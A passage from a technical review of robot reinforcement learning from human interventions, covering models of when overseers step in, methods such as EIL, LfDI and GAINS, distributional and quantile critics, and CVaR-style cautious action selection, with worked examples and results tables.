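The first two terms give the advantage of the person's action over what they expect from the robot. The constant c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the advantage minus the effort into a probability. If the advantage is 2 and the effort is 1, the probability that the person intervenes is about 84%. If the effort is 3, it drops to about 16%, although the person expects the robot's action to be just as bad.

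This makes the absence of an intervention harder to interpret. An overseer who leaves the robot alone probably approves of what it is doing if stepping in is easy, but may disapprove and do nothing if stepping in is tiring or awkward. The overseer's mental model of the robot can also be out of date, because under HIL-SERL the policy keeps changing during training. An overseer who has watched the robot straighten the connector five times may trust it on the sixth, just after an update has changed its behaviour.

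MILE uses the model to train the robot. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action rises with the action's value in a fixed mathematical relation, so the policy's probabilities can replace the Q values in the formula. One network learns the policy and another learns the person's expectations. Training adjusts both networks to reproduce when the person intervened, and also moves the policy towards the person's corrections. Steps without an intervention also affect the policy, because training fits it to the person's decisions not to intervene.

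Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE's predictions with ten people and a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. They intervened 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted the interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention, which would be right about 60% to 70% of the time. In a separate test with one person, the robot started with a policy that couldn't complete the task and reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each.

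MILE assumes the overseer looks only at the current state, though Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The progress model includes this waiting but has no term for effort or for the fragility of the jar. A realistic model of the overseer probably needs all three. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their model with the single-action rule and with chance, so their scores don't show how MILE would do on the same data.

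### Blaming a window of steps

If the overseer may intervene late, one remedy is to treat several steps before the takeover as mistakes. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) did this with Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which learned to avoid collisions in a driving task from about one minute of expert control.

EIL assumes that the overseer considers some states and actions good enough and takes over as soon as the robot leaves that set. It therefore labels the last part of the robot's drive before the takeover as bad, everything before that as good enough, and the person's own actions as examples to copy. Spencer and colleagues set the length of the bad part as a fraction of the robot's drive. They can also label the first part of the person's drive as bad, since the person starts from a place where the robot should not have been.

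A network then learns a cost for each action in each state. Training pushes the cost above a threshold for bad steps and below it for good ones, and gives the person's action a lower cost than the alternatives. The robot chooses the action with the lowest cost. Unlike HG-DAgger, EIL therefore learns both that the edge of the road is a bad place to be and how to get away from it.

The labels depend on the size of the window. In the USB episode, the robot took 50 steps before the takeover, so a window of a tenth marks steps 46 to 50 as bad. If the real mistake was a tilted grasp at step 20, EIL labels the grasp as good enough and trains the network directly on that wrong label, whereas RLIF relies on the critic to lower the grasp's value. A window that reached back to step 20 would catch the grasp, but it would also mark every sound movement after it as bad.

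### Learning a cost from late interventions

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, try to find the bad steps within a long window. Their method, LfDI, treats the overseer as keeping a running total of errors. Each action has a hidden cost, and the overseer takes over when the total for the last w steps passes a threshold α. An overseer who is distracted, or who trusts the robot to recover, has a higher threshold than an attentive one and steps in later.

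After an intervention, the overseer says roughly how late it was by choosing one of four levels:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail unless somebody acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the overseer could no longer prevent the failure.

These labels let LfDI compare stretches of driving without knowing the cost of any single step. Suppose one stretch ended in an intervention at level 3, so its total cost must have passed 3. The overseer watched another stretch with a threshold of 2 and did not intervene, so its total cost was at most 2. The first stretch therefore had the higher total cost. If the overseer had used a threshold of 4 for the second stretch, its total could be anything up to 4, and the robot could not determine which stretch had the higher cost.

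A network c(s, a) learns costs that agree with these comparisons. It assigns the probability that stretch i cost more than stretch j as

$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}$$

where C_i and C_j are the sums of the network's costs over each stretch. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. Training raises it towards 100% when i is the stretch that must have cost more. Ordinary lane-keeping appears in both interrupted and uninterrupted stretches, so a high cost for it wouldn't help to tell them apart. Drifting towards another car appears mostly in interrupted ones, so the cost gathers there.

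The full loss for the cost network is

$$L_{\text{cost}} = \beta L_{\text{pref}} + \big(c(s, a^* + \epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term, with weight β, penalizes wrong answers to the comparisons. The second adds random noise ε to an overseer's action a\* and requires the cost of the resulting action to equal the size of the noise. This gives the costs a scale and sets the cost of the overseer's own action to zero. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small. LfDI then trains the policy to copy the overseer where it has the overseer's actions, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

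Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human overseers in a driving simulator. The car had to travel as far as possible along a four-lane highway in 500 steps. A run ended early if the car crashed or left the road. Distances and speeds below are in the simulator's units.

| Method | Distance | Runs that ended early | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 2.77 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 2.34 |
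| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 2.23 |
| LfDI with imprecise delay labels | 706 | 58% | 2.20 |
| LfDI without unsupervised drives | 833 | 50% | 2.29 |
| LfDI without the noise term | 381 | 99% | 3.01 |

LfDI drove about 19% slower than EIL, but EIL's speed is not a notable result. At EIL's speed, a distance of 130 takes about 47 of the 500 steps. The comparison with HG-DAgger is more useful, because LfDI drove only about 5% slower and reduced early endings by more than half.

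The rows below LfDI show where the improvement came from. The imprecise labels were the delay levels the experimenters had requested in advance, instead of those the overseer reported afterwards. Using them raised early endings from 34% to 58%, so the overseer's reports mattered a great deal. Without the noise term, the cost network could learn only from the comparisons. Knowing when people intervened was not enough to learn a usable cost, and the car crashed or left the road in nearly every run.

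LfDI also learned from drives that nobody supervised, where any crash automatically counted as level 4. Crashes do no harm in simulation, but collecting such data on a real robot would mean letting it fail with nobody ready to stop it, which is what the overseer is there to prevent. For hardware, the 50% figure is therefore fairer to compare with HG-DAgger's 85%. The highway test also used more than 2,200 interventions, which would be a lot of work for anyone supervising a physical robot.

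The gains were smaller on the other roads. At a roundabout, 24% of LfDI's runs ended early, compared with 30% for EIL and 36% for HG-DAgger. For an unprotected left turn, the rates were 40%, 44% and 45%, and LfDI completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger. EIL did much better here than on the highway, so a fixed window can work reasonably well on some tasks.

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by training HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid with equal amounts of data at three levels of delay. They used a computer as the overseer so that they could control the timing precisely. HG-DAgger's reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. LfDI reached 3,863 with long delays, recovering a little over 60% of the reward HG-DAgger lost between short and long delays.

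### When a later takeover is better

Early interventions aren't always the most useful. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated expert took over at one of six fixed points in a task that involved opening a drawer and grasping an object in an unfamiliar pose. The expert then finished the attempt, and the robot trained on the same number of expert actions for each takeover point. The robot's success rate was 42% after training on immediate takeovers and 78% after training on takeovers at step 80. In the early takeovers, much of the expert's effort went into movements the robot could already make.

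This result concerns what a robot can copy from the expert, but a penalty works best when it falls close to the mistake. If the overseer steps in before anything has gone wrong, the penalty falls on a good action, and the robot learns to avoid something it should keep doing. If the overseer waits to give a more useful demonstration, the penalty may fall further from the mistake. A system that learns from both the correction and the intervention therefore can't assume that the same timing is best for both.

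Zhao and colleagues also detect late takeovers without asking anyone, by comparing the robot's last movement with the expert's first. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's movement, the takeover probably came too late, and the system asks for help earlier next time. A signal like this might help automate the delay labels, as Zhu and colleagues suggest doing. In the USB task, it would detect a late takeover if the overseer pulled the connector straight back out after a bad press. It would probably miss one if the overseer took over because the arm had been hovering, since there would be little movement to reverse.

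## Choosing actions by their worse outcomes

Overseers react at different moments, so the same movement from the same position may end in a takeover in one attempt and in success in the next. The critics in HIL-SERL and RLIF estimate only the average return across such attempts. GAINS estimates how the returns spread around that average and, during training, chooses movements by the lower part of the spread.

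### What an average hides

Suppose the USB arm has brought the connector to the slot at a slight tilt. The rewards and discount factor come from GAINS's simulated tasks, where success gives a reward of 10 and a takeover gives −1. The arm could press straight away (action A). In three out of five attempts, the connector slides in after three or four steps, for a return of about 9. In the other two, the overseer takes over, the attempt fails anyway, and the return is −1. Or the arm could pull back and straighten the connector first (action B). This always works, but it takes 23 to 30 steps, so discounting reduces the return to between 4 and 5.

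| Action | Five equally likely returns | Average | Average of the lowest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: press now | −1, −1, 9, 9, 9 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| B: straighten first | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

A critic that estimates only average returns ranks A above B, so the overseer has to step in on 40% of attempts. B ranks higher when the actions are compared by their lowest three returns.

As with the hasty route earlier, a larger penalty could also change the choice. Here, B has the better average once the penalty for a takeover exceeds 2.5. But someone has to find the right penalty for each task, and in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, a study of simulated driving, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) warn that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training.

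Zhang and colleagues write the spread as a mixture over the ways the overseer might behave:

$$P(Z) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(Z)$$

Z is the return that follows an action. Each possible sequence i of future interventions has a probability w_i and its own distribution of returns P_i. An attentive overseer might interrupt the press at once, while a distracted one might let it finish. The return is also uncertain because the policy draws its later movements at random and the cameras may not show exactly how far the connector is tilted.

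### Estimating quantiles instead of an average

A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of outcomes falls. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and one return in ten lies below the 0.1 quantile. A distributional critic outputs several quantiles for each action in each state, while an ordinary critic outputs one number.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, trained the critic to predict a fixed number of equally likely values for the return. An earlier method had fixed the values and learned their probabilities, which required knowing the range of returns in advance. Each predicted value estimates the quantile at the middle of an equal slice of probability, so five values estimate the 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 quantiles.

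The training loss for the quantile at fraction τ is lopsided:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]), \qquad u = y - z$$

Here z is the current estimate, y is a target for the return, and the bracketed term is 1 if the target falls below the estimate and 0 otherwise. For the 0.1 quantile, a target above the estimate pulls it up with a force of 0.1, and a target below pulls it down with a force of 0.9. The forces balance when targets land above the estimate nine times as often as below. If the estimate for action A is 0, the average upward pull is 0.06 and the average downward pull is 0.36, so the estimate falls until it reaches −1.

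The critic computes its targets from the next state, as an ordinary critic does, but it passes back the whole spread of returns. If the next action has possible returns of −1 and 9, the action before it gets discounted targets of −0.97 and 8.73. An ordinary critic would pass back only the discounted average, 4.85.

### The learning target in GAINS

GAINS builds on truncated quantile critics (TQC). *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced TQC to stop critics from overestimating returns. Overestimation arises even when a critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5. A policy that shifts towards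 high estimates therefore favours actions the critic has overestimated, and the learning targets then carry these errors back to earlier steps.

Zhang and colleagues observed the problem on real robots, which kept returning to bad states even after repeated corrections. They attribute this to several causes, including the difference between the person's actions and the policy's, and the large number of training updates per new piece of data.

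GAINS has two critics with 25 quantiles each. For every stored step, the learner draws a next action a′ from the policy, and slowly changing copies of the critics output 50 values for it. The learner sorts these values, discards the d highest and turns the rest into targets:

$$y_j = r + \gamma\,\hat z_{(j)}(s',a'), \qquad j = 1,\dots,50-d$$

The formula leaves out the bonus for variety. Zhang and colleagues set d to 2, so their formula keeps 48 of the 50 values. Kuznetsov and colleagues count the discarded values per critic, so in their version the same setting would remove four of the 50, or 8%.

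Truncation lowers the average more for an action whose outcomes vary more. If the next action is A, the 50 values are 20 at −1 and 30 at 9, and discarding two of the 9s lowers their average from 5.0 to 4.83. For B, the average drops only from 4.40 to 4.38. Truncation therefore favours caution slightly, but A still has the higher average.

Pooling the values before discarding any also gives some protection against a critic whose values are far too high, because most of the highest values will come from that critic. But when GAINS discards two values, an inflated critic still contributes 23 of its 25. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that TQC is sensitive to the number discarded and that the best number differs between environments. Zhang and colleagues, however, list a single setting for all their tasks.

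### Why the loss has a threshold of 10

The learner compares every quantile estimate with every target and computes a loss from the error δ = y − z:

$$L_\tau(\delta) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[\delta<0]\big|\cdot L_H(\delta), \qquad L_H(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa\\ \kappa\left(|\delta| - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\right) & \text{if } |\delta| > \kappa\end{cases}$$

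This is the quantile Huber loss. Its gradient grows in magnitude with the error up to κ and stays constant beyond that, which keeps a few extreme targets from distorting the critic's estimates.

Researchers usually set κ to 1. In GAINS, the first time the arm seats the plug, the critic may estimate a return of 0 when the target is 10. With κ at 1, that error produces no larger a correction than an error of 1 would. GAINS sets κ to 10, the success reward, which makes the correction ten times as large, so the value of a rare success spreads back to earlier steps more quickly.

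The larger threshold also changes what the loss estimates, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Dabney and colleagues point out that the loss is a lopsided squared error between −κ and κ. Minimising a lopsided squared error gives expectiles, which are related to quantiles but depend on how far away each outcome lies as well as on how often it occurs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) sets out the formula. Returns in the simulated tasks run from roughly −1 to 10, so with κ at 10 almost every error falls in the squared region.

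Action A's five estimates would then be about 0.4, 2.9, 5.0, 6.8 and 8.3, instead of −1, −1, 9, 9 and 9. The lowest three average 2.8, compared with 4.2 for B, so B still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

The difference grows as the estimates pass back to earlier steps. If the learner treats these five numbers as the possible returns of the next action, the lowest estimate for the movement before it is about 2.1 and the highest about 6.9, even without discounting. True quantiles would have stayed at −1 and 9. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that when a critic treats expectiles as possible returns in this way, its estimates converge to a single value over successive updates. The warning from a risky press may therefore fade within a few steps, leaving the lower estimates for earlier movements close to the average.

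How much this matters for GAINS is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues plot a wide spread of estimated returns early in training on a box-pushing task, so the spread does not vanish everywhere. Hoel and colleagues also used a threshold of 10, with rewards of 10 and −10, and choosing actions by the lower part of their critics' estimates still made the driving much more careful. But the gap between success and a collision could reach 20 in their task, so more of the errors lay outside the squared region.

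### Training the policy and choosing a movement

GAINS trains the policy on averages. For each critic m, the learner averages the 25 values to get Q^m(s, a), and it then uses the lower of the two results:

$$L_{\text{actor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q_{\min}(s,a)\big], \qquad Q_{\min} = \min(Q^1, Q^2)$$

The first term, with weight η, is the bonus for variety. The second shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Because it uses the minimum over the critics, a high estimate from only one critic is not enough to shift the policy towards an action. Kuznetsov and colleagues criticised this minimum as coarse and wasteful because it ignores every estimate except the lowest, and TQC instead trains its policy on the average over all critics. GAINS combines the minimum with TQC's truncation.

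If both critics estimate A and B correctly, the policy drifts towards A, since 5.0 is more than 4.4. The policy is cautious about errors in the critics but indifferent to how widely the outcomes vary. Caution about varying outcomes comes in when the arm has to move. The computer draws N candidate actions from the policy, adds up the low quantiles of each and executes the candidate with the highest total:

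$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_i \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_t)} \;\sum_{m=1}^{2}\; \sum_{k:\,\tau_k \le \tau_{\text{th}}} z_k^m(s_t, a_i)$$

The quantile threshold τ_th sets how many of the lowest quantiles count toward an action's score. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 for lifting a cube and straightening a rope, and 0.7 for arranging boxes and opening a cabinet. With 25 quantiles at the midpoints of equal slices of probability, a threshold of 0.5 includes the lowest 13 from each critic, and 0.7 includes the lowest 18. Each candidate action's total adds up the same number of values, so ranking by total is the same as ranking by average.

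This rule can only choose among movements that the policy proposes. If one draw in five is a straightening movement, five candidates include at least one 67% of the time, and ten candidates 89% of the time. As the policy drifts towards pressing, careful candidates become rarer. The number of candidates therefore affects how cautious the robot is in practice, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

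A larger N also has a drawback, because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high. This is the same effect that made the higher of two estimates average 5.5 in the example above. With many candidates, the chosen action may be the one whose risk the critics underestimate the most.

### How cautious is a threshold of 0.5?

The average of the lowest fraction α of outcomes has a name in finance, conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

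$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

F_Z⁻¹(τ) is the quantile of the return at fraction τ. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a network to output the quantile at any requested fraction, so CVaR can be estimated from the quantiles at fractions between 0 and α. Zhang and colleagues distinguish GAINS from earlier work on CVaR because GAINS aims to avoid interventions, while the earlier methods dealt with risk in general or with limits fixed in advance. But the GAINS selection rule also estimates CVaR, with α equal to the quantile threshold, at least when the critics' outputs are close to true quantiles.

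If an action ends in a takeover and a return of −1 with probability p, and otherwise returns 9, its average return is 9 − 10p. When p is below α, its CVaR is 9 − 10p/α. A threshold of α = 0.5 therefore doubles the weight of the takeover, and α = 0.7 multiplies it by about 1.4.

| Chance of a takeover | Average | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
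| 10% | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The last row is action A. Its exact score at 0.5 is 1.0. The earlier example gave 2.3 because five quantiles are too few to split the range precisely. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot treats a 10% chance of a takeover as a certainty. At 0.5, it treats the same chance as 20% and would still press if the safe alternative were worth less than 7. GAINS's settings are mild, and calling the resulting scores "worst case" would be misleading.

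Mild caution can nevertheless change behaviour a great deal. Hoel and colleagues trained a simulated truck to cross a junction where buildings hid some of the other traffic. When traffic was sparse, a truck trained on averages drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of tests. With α at 0.5, the truck slowed down before the hidden area and collided in 0.1% of tests, although an average crossing took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8. Both critics had estimated a small chance of a collision, but the average let the truck accept it. In dense traffic, where stopping was often necessary anyway, Hoel and colleagues tried five levels:

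| α | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 removed about two thirds of the collisions and made crossings take 12% longer. Lowering it to 0.1 cut the collision rate by another 0.4 percentage points and added 8 seconds. These figures are for finished policies trained for three million steps in simulation, which is far more data than an arm learning on hardware has, so they show what a threshold can achieve once the critic has learned to estimate the risks.

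There are also risks that no threshold can detect. The lowest of 25 quantiles sits at a fraction of 0.02, so an accurate quantile critic would miss any outcome rarer than one in fifty. An action that ends badly once in a hundred attempts would get the same 25 values as a safe one. The squared region of GAINS's loss helps detect such risks, because expectiles respond to distant outcomes even when they are rare. With a 1% chance of −1 and a 99% chance of 9, the lowest expectile would be about 5.7, noticeably below the 9 that a safe action would get.

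The lower part of the range also mixes interventions with ordinary failures. Suppose a third action, a gentle wiggle, succeeds in two attempts out of five and otherwise runs out of time harmlessly, for returns of 0, 0, 0, 9 and 9. Its lowest three returns average 0, compared with 2.3 for the press, so GAINS would choose the press even though it leads to takeovers. Missing the success reward lowers the return by about 9, and a takeover lowers it by only 1 more, so a low score mostly reflects the chance of not finishing the task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this mixture by using a separate critic for costs and averaging the highest costs.

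### Whose future the critic estimates

GAINS's critics estimate an action's return as if the robot's later actions came straight from the policy. In training, however, the robot chooses each of those actions by the selection rule. Hoel and colleagues describe how this kind of mismatch can lead to bad decisions.

In their example, the agent first chooses between stopping, for a certain return of 0, and continuing. If it continues, it chooses between a certain return of 1 and a gamble with a higher average return. A policy trained on averages takes the gamble, so its critic estimates a low CVaR for continuing. A cautious rule that uses this critic therefore stops and gets 0, even though it would have declined the gamble and got 1 if it had continued.

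The method Hoel and colleagues criticised trained on averages and became cautious only after training. GAINS is cautious while it collects data, which changes what the buffer contains, but its targets still use actions drawn from the policy. In the USB task, a slightly tilted grasp might score poorly because the policy tends to press immediately afterwards, even though the selection rule would have straightened the connector. The robot would then be too cautious. Training a separate policy on the lower quantiles would remove this mismatch between the policy and the selection rule, so Hoel and colleagues retrain for each level of α.

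### Actions the robot has never tried

So far, the critics' estimates have reflected how often each action goes wrong. But the arm has never tried pressing a few millimetres off the slot, so the estimates for that action can only be extrapolated from good presses, and they might be 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The lowest three average 8.7, so the selection rule ranks the untested press above both A and B.

Dabney and colleagues already noted in 2017 that a distribution over returns is not designed to capture uncertainty about the estimates themselves. Two kinds of pessimism follow from this distinction:

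- Pessimism about varying outcomes lowers the score of an action that sometimes ends badly. More data makes the estimate of the spread more accurate but does not reduce the spread, because the outcomes really do vary. Researchers call this aleatoric or intrinsic uncertainty.
- Pessimism about missing data lowers the score of an action that the robot has rarely tried, even if every estimate for it is high. Trying the action reduces this uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic or parametric.

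GAINS's selection rule is almost entirely of the first kind. It adds the two critics' values, so disagreement between them makes no difference. If one critic's low quantiles for an action average 9 and the other's average 1, the action gets the same total as one for which both average 5. The policy's training does respond to disagreement, because it uses the lower of the two critics' estimates. This makes the policy less likely to propose the disputed action later, but it does not affect the choice among candidates already proposed.

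Comparing two critics is also a weak test of unfamiliarity. They learn from the same buffer and the same pooled targets, so they may extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. Hoel and colleagues used ten critics and took two steps to keep them different. Each stored step entered each critic's own buffer with a probability of one half, and each critic's output included a fixed, randomly initialised network. With enough data, the trainable part of each critic learns to compensate for the random part, but far from the data it does not, so the critics disagree there.

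They tested this by training the truck in traffic moving at up to 15 metres per second and then raising the other cars' top speed to 25. Without a check for disagreement, collisions rose sharply. Stopping the truck before the junction whenever its critics disagreed too much cut collisions almost to zero, but more runs timed out. A version with ten distributional critics covered both kinds of uncertainty. It took 96 hours to train on a desktop computer, against 24 for a single distributional critic, although the code was not optimised for speed. A robot that has to update its critics while it practises has less computing time to spare.

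### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions directly

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds pessimism about missing data into the critic's loss. Offline learning uses only a fixed set of recorded experience, so the learner cannot correct an inflated estimate by trying the action.

Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual squared error:

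$$L = \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The distribution μ stands for the actions the policy currently favours, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Training lowers the estimates for favoured actions and raises them for recorded ones. If the critic were a simple table with an entry for each action, one update would give

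$$Q(s,a) = y - \lambda\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where π_β is how often the action occurs in the data. Suppose the policy chooses the misaligned press 40% of the time and the data contains it 5% of the time. With λ at 0.1, its estimate drops by 0.7. If straightening makes up 40% of the policy's choices and 80% of the data, its estimate rises by 0.05. The correction depends on how well the data covers an action, and an action with perfectly consistent recorded outcomes still loses value if the policy chooses it much more often than the data does.

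Kumar and colleagues prove that, with λ large enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole stays below its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single unfamiliar action can still be too high. In their tests on recorded data, the method often learned policies with two to five times the return of those from earlier methods. It can also be too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reports that using targets computed over several steps of recorded experience reduces this excess pessimism and outperforms single-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks.

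A robot that is still practising faces a harder trade-off than an offline learner. A strong penalty for unfamiliar actions keeps it close to what it has already done, including the person's corrections, so it may never discover a quicker insertion, while a weak one lets it test the misaligned press. GAINS does not penalise individual actions for being unfamiliar. The policy keeps most candidate actions near behaviour it has learned, and on real robots it starts with 20 demonstrations. But if it proposes an untested press with a good estimated range, the arm will try it unless the overseer stops it.

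## What pessimistic exploration achieved and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS, which combines an intervention penalty with pessimistic exploration, on four simulated tasks and two real ones. It did much better than earlier methods on the harder tasks. But pessimism explains only part of that lead, and too much pessimism slowed learning.

### The test conditions

In simulation, a robot had to lift a cube, open a cabinet, push three boxes to their targets or straighten a rope. An attempt ended when the robot succeeded, ran out of time or committed a safety violation, such as leaving the workspace, exceeding a speed limit or colliding with itself.

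A person at a keyboard decided when to intervene, but a second policy that had already learned the task then took control of the robot and made the corrections.

| Task | Steps per attempt | Takeovers allowed per attempt | Method that trained the correcting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-Cube | 50 | 5 | SAC |
| Open-Cabinet | 50 | 5 | SAC |
| Arrange-Boxes | 200 | 15 | GAINS |
| Straighten-Rope | 70 | 10 | GAINS |

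Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, learned slowly and unstably on the boxes and the rope, so Zhang and colleagues used GAINS, with extra rewards for partial progress, to train the correcting policies for those two tasks. Every method received corrections from the same policies, which makes the comparison easier to repeat. But GAINS may learn especially easily from corrections by another GAINS policy, and it had its clearest lead on these two tasks. A test with corrections from another source would show how much this matters.

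Trained policies probably also correct robots better than most people do. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human supervisors' corrections did not consistently bring the robot closer to success. The simulated tests of GAINS therefore have realistic intervention timing but unrealistic corrections.

Zhang and colleagues also modified some of the methods they compared with GAINS. They gave RLIF the same success rewards and violation penalties as GAINS. Sirius, an imitation method that uses interventions to set the weight of each recorded step, got more frequent updates and the same network design as GAINS. All the methods shared HIL-SERL's separate buffer for corrections and its pretrained image network. The results therefore compare ways of learning within one system, and the original systems might rank differently.

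### Success in simulation and on real robots

GAINS reached 94% success on Arrange-Boxes, and its finished policy committed no violations. Zhang and colleagues report that it led RLIF by 44%, AWAC by 63%, HIL-SERL by 67% and Sirius by 75%. These are probably percentage points, which would put the other methods at 50%, 31%, 27% and 19%. AWAC imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those its critic scores as better than usual.

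On the easier tasks, the cube and the cabinet, AWAC did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other baselines. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the corrections were reliable, so imitating them worked well. GAINS may add little when the corrections are good and the task is short. Its overall lead over RLIF, which they report as 22%, is only half its lead on the boxes.

On real hardware, GAINS trained one robot arm to pick up a spoon and another to insert a USB plug. People corrected the arms by remote control, so GAINS had to learn from how they moved the arms as well as when they intervened. It passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes on both tasks, and its final attempts were shorter than the 20 human demonstrations it started with.

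The success rate covers the latest ten training attempts in each of three runs, 30 in total, and an attempt with an intervention counts as a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in at least 28 of 30 attempts only about 4% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck unless the rate fluctuated a lot during training.

The tests on real robots mainly show that GAINS learns quickly. HIL-SERL reached 100% on Luo and colleagues' own USB task within two and a half hours, so it might have caught up with GAINS given more practice. All the evidence about safety violations comes from simulation, because Zhang and colleagues did not allow violations on the real robots.

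They also tested how well the finished simulated policies recovered from disturbances, with 100 trials per method on each task. For the cube and the boxes, they added random noise to several consecutive actions. On the cabinet task, they either did the same or forced the gripper away from the handle. On the rope task, they doubled the size of the robot's movements and, in half of the trials, also swapped lifting and lowering. GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average, 43 percentage points more than HIL-SERL.

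The training had partly prepared the robots for this demanding test. The correcting policies had practised with noisy actions, so their corrections showed how to recover from similar errors. Every method saw these corrections, but GAINS made better use of them than HIL-SERL. The test doesn't show how GAINS would handle a disturbance unlike any its correctors had practised with, such as a connector that slips in the gripper.

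No independent team appears to have replicated these results. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their own method, which rewards corrections, with six others, but did not include GAINS. RLIF and HIL-SERL, which scored low on the boxes in Zhang and colleagues' system, also failed to learn within the available practice time in Teegavarapu and colleagues' runs with four human supervisors and a simulated arm.

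### How much pessimism contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of GAINS mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining the robot on Arrange-Boxes. Without pessimistic exploration, the robot executed whatever movement it drew from its policy. Success fell by 13.4% and total violations during training rose by 28, on average over three runs.

If the difference is again in percentage points, GAINS without pessimism would still reach about 81%, 31 points more than RLIF, so most of its lead came from other parts of the system. Success also clearly fell when Zhang and colleagues replaced the critic's range of returns with a single average. The separate effects can't be added up, because pessimistic exploration needs a range of returns.

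Removing pessimism stopped the robot from judging movements by the lower part of their range, but it also stopped the robot from choosing the best of several candidates. Choosing among candidates might help even if the robot judged them by their averages. A fairer control would have the robot still choose the best candidate, but by average.

Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this control when they varied the quantile threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the robot adds up 23 of the 25 quantiles from each critic, so it ranks candidates almost by their averages. Success on Arrange-Boxes then stayed below 80%, no better than when the robot didn't choose among candidates at all. The gain therefore seems to come from focusing on the lower quantiles.

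It is less clear why a small change in the threshold matters so much. By the earlier arithmetic, a threshold of 0.7 multiplies the weight of a rare takeover by about 1.4, and a threshold of 0.9 by about 1.1. Avoiding takeovers may be only part of the explanation. Pessimism may also help by stopping the robot from pursuing successes that the critic wrongly predicts. A critic's overestimates do the most harm in the highest quantiles, and a threshold of 0.7 ignores seven of these quantiles per critic, compared with two at 0.9.

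The experiment also can't show how much intervention penalties alone would have reduced violations. In simulation, every violation carried its own penalty of 1 and ended the attempt, so the robot could no longer earn the success reward of 10. It could therefore learn to avoid violations even if nobody ever intervened. On the real robots, a dangerous movement was penalized only if the overseer took over.

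### Caution and the speed of learning

Safety during training matters most on real hardware, where practice is also slow and expensive. The effect of caution on sample efficiency is part of safety, because a cautious robot that needs twice as many attempts may have more accidents in total than a less cautious one that learns quickly.

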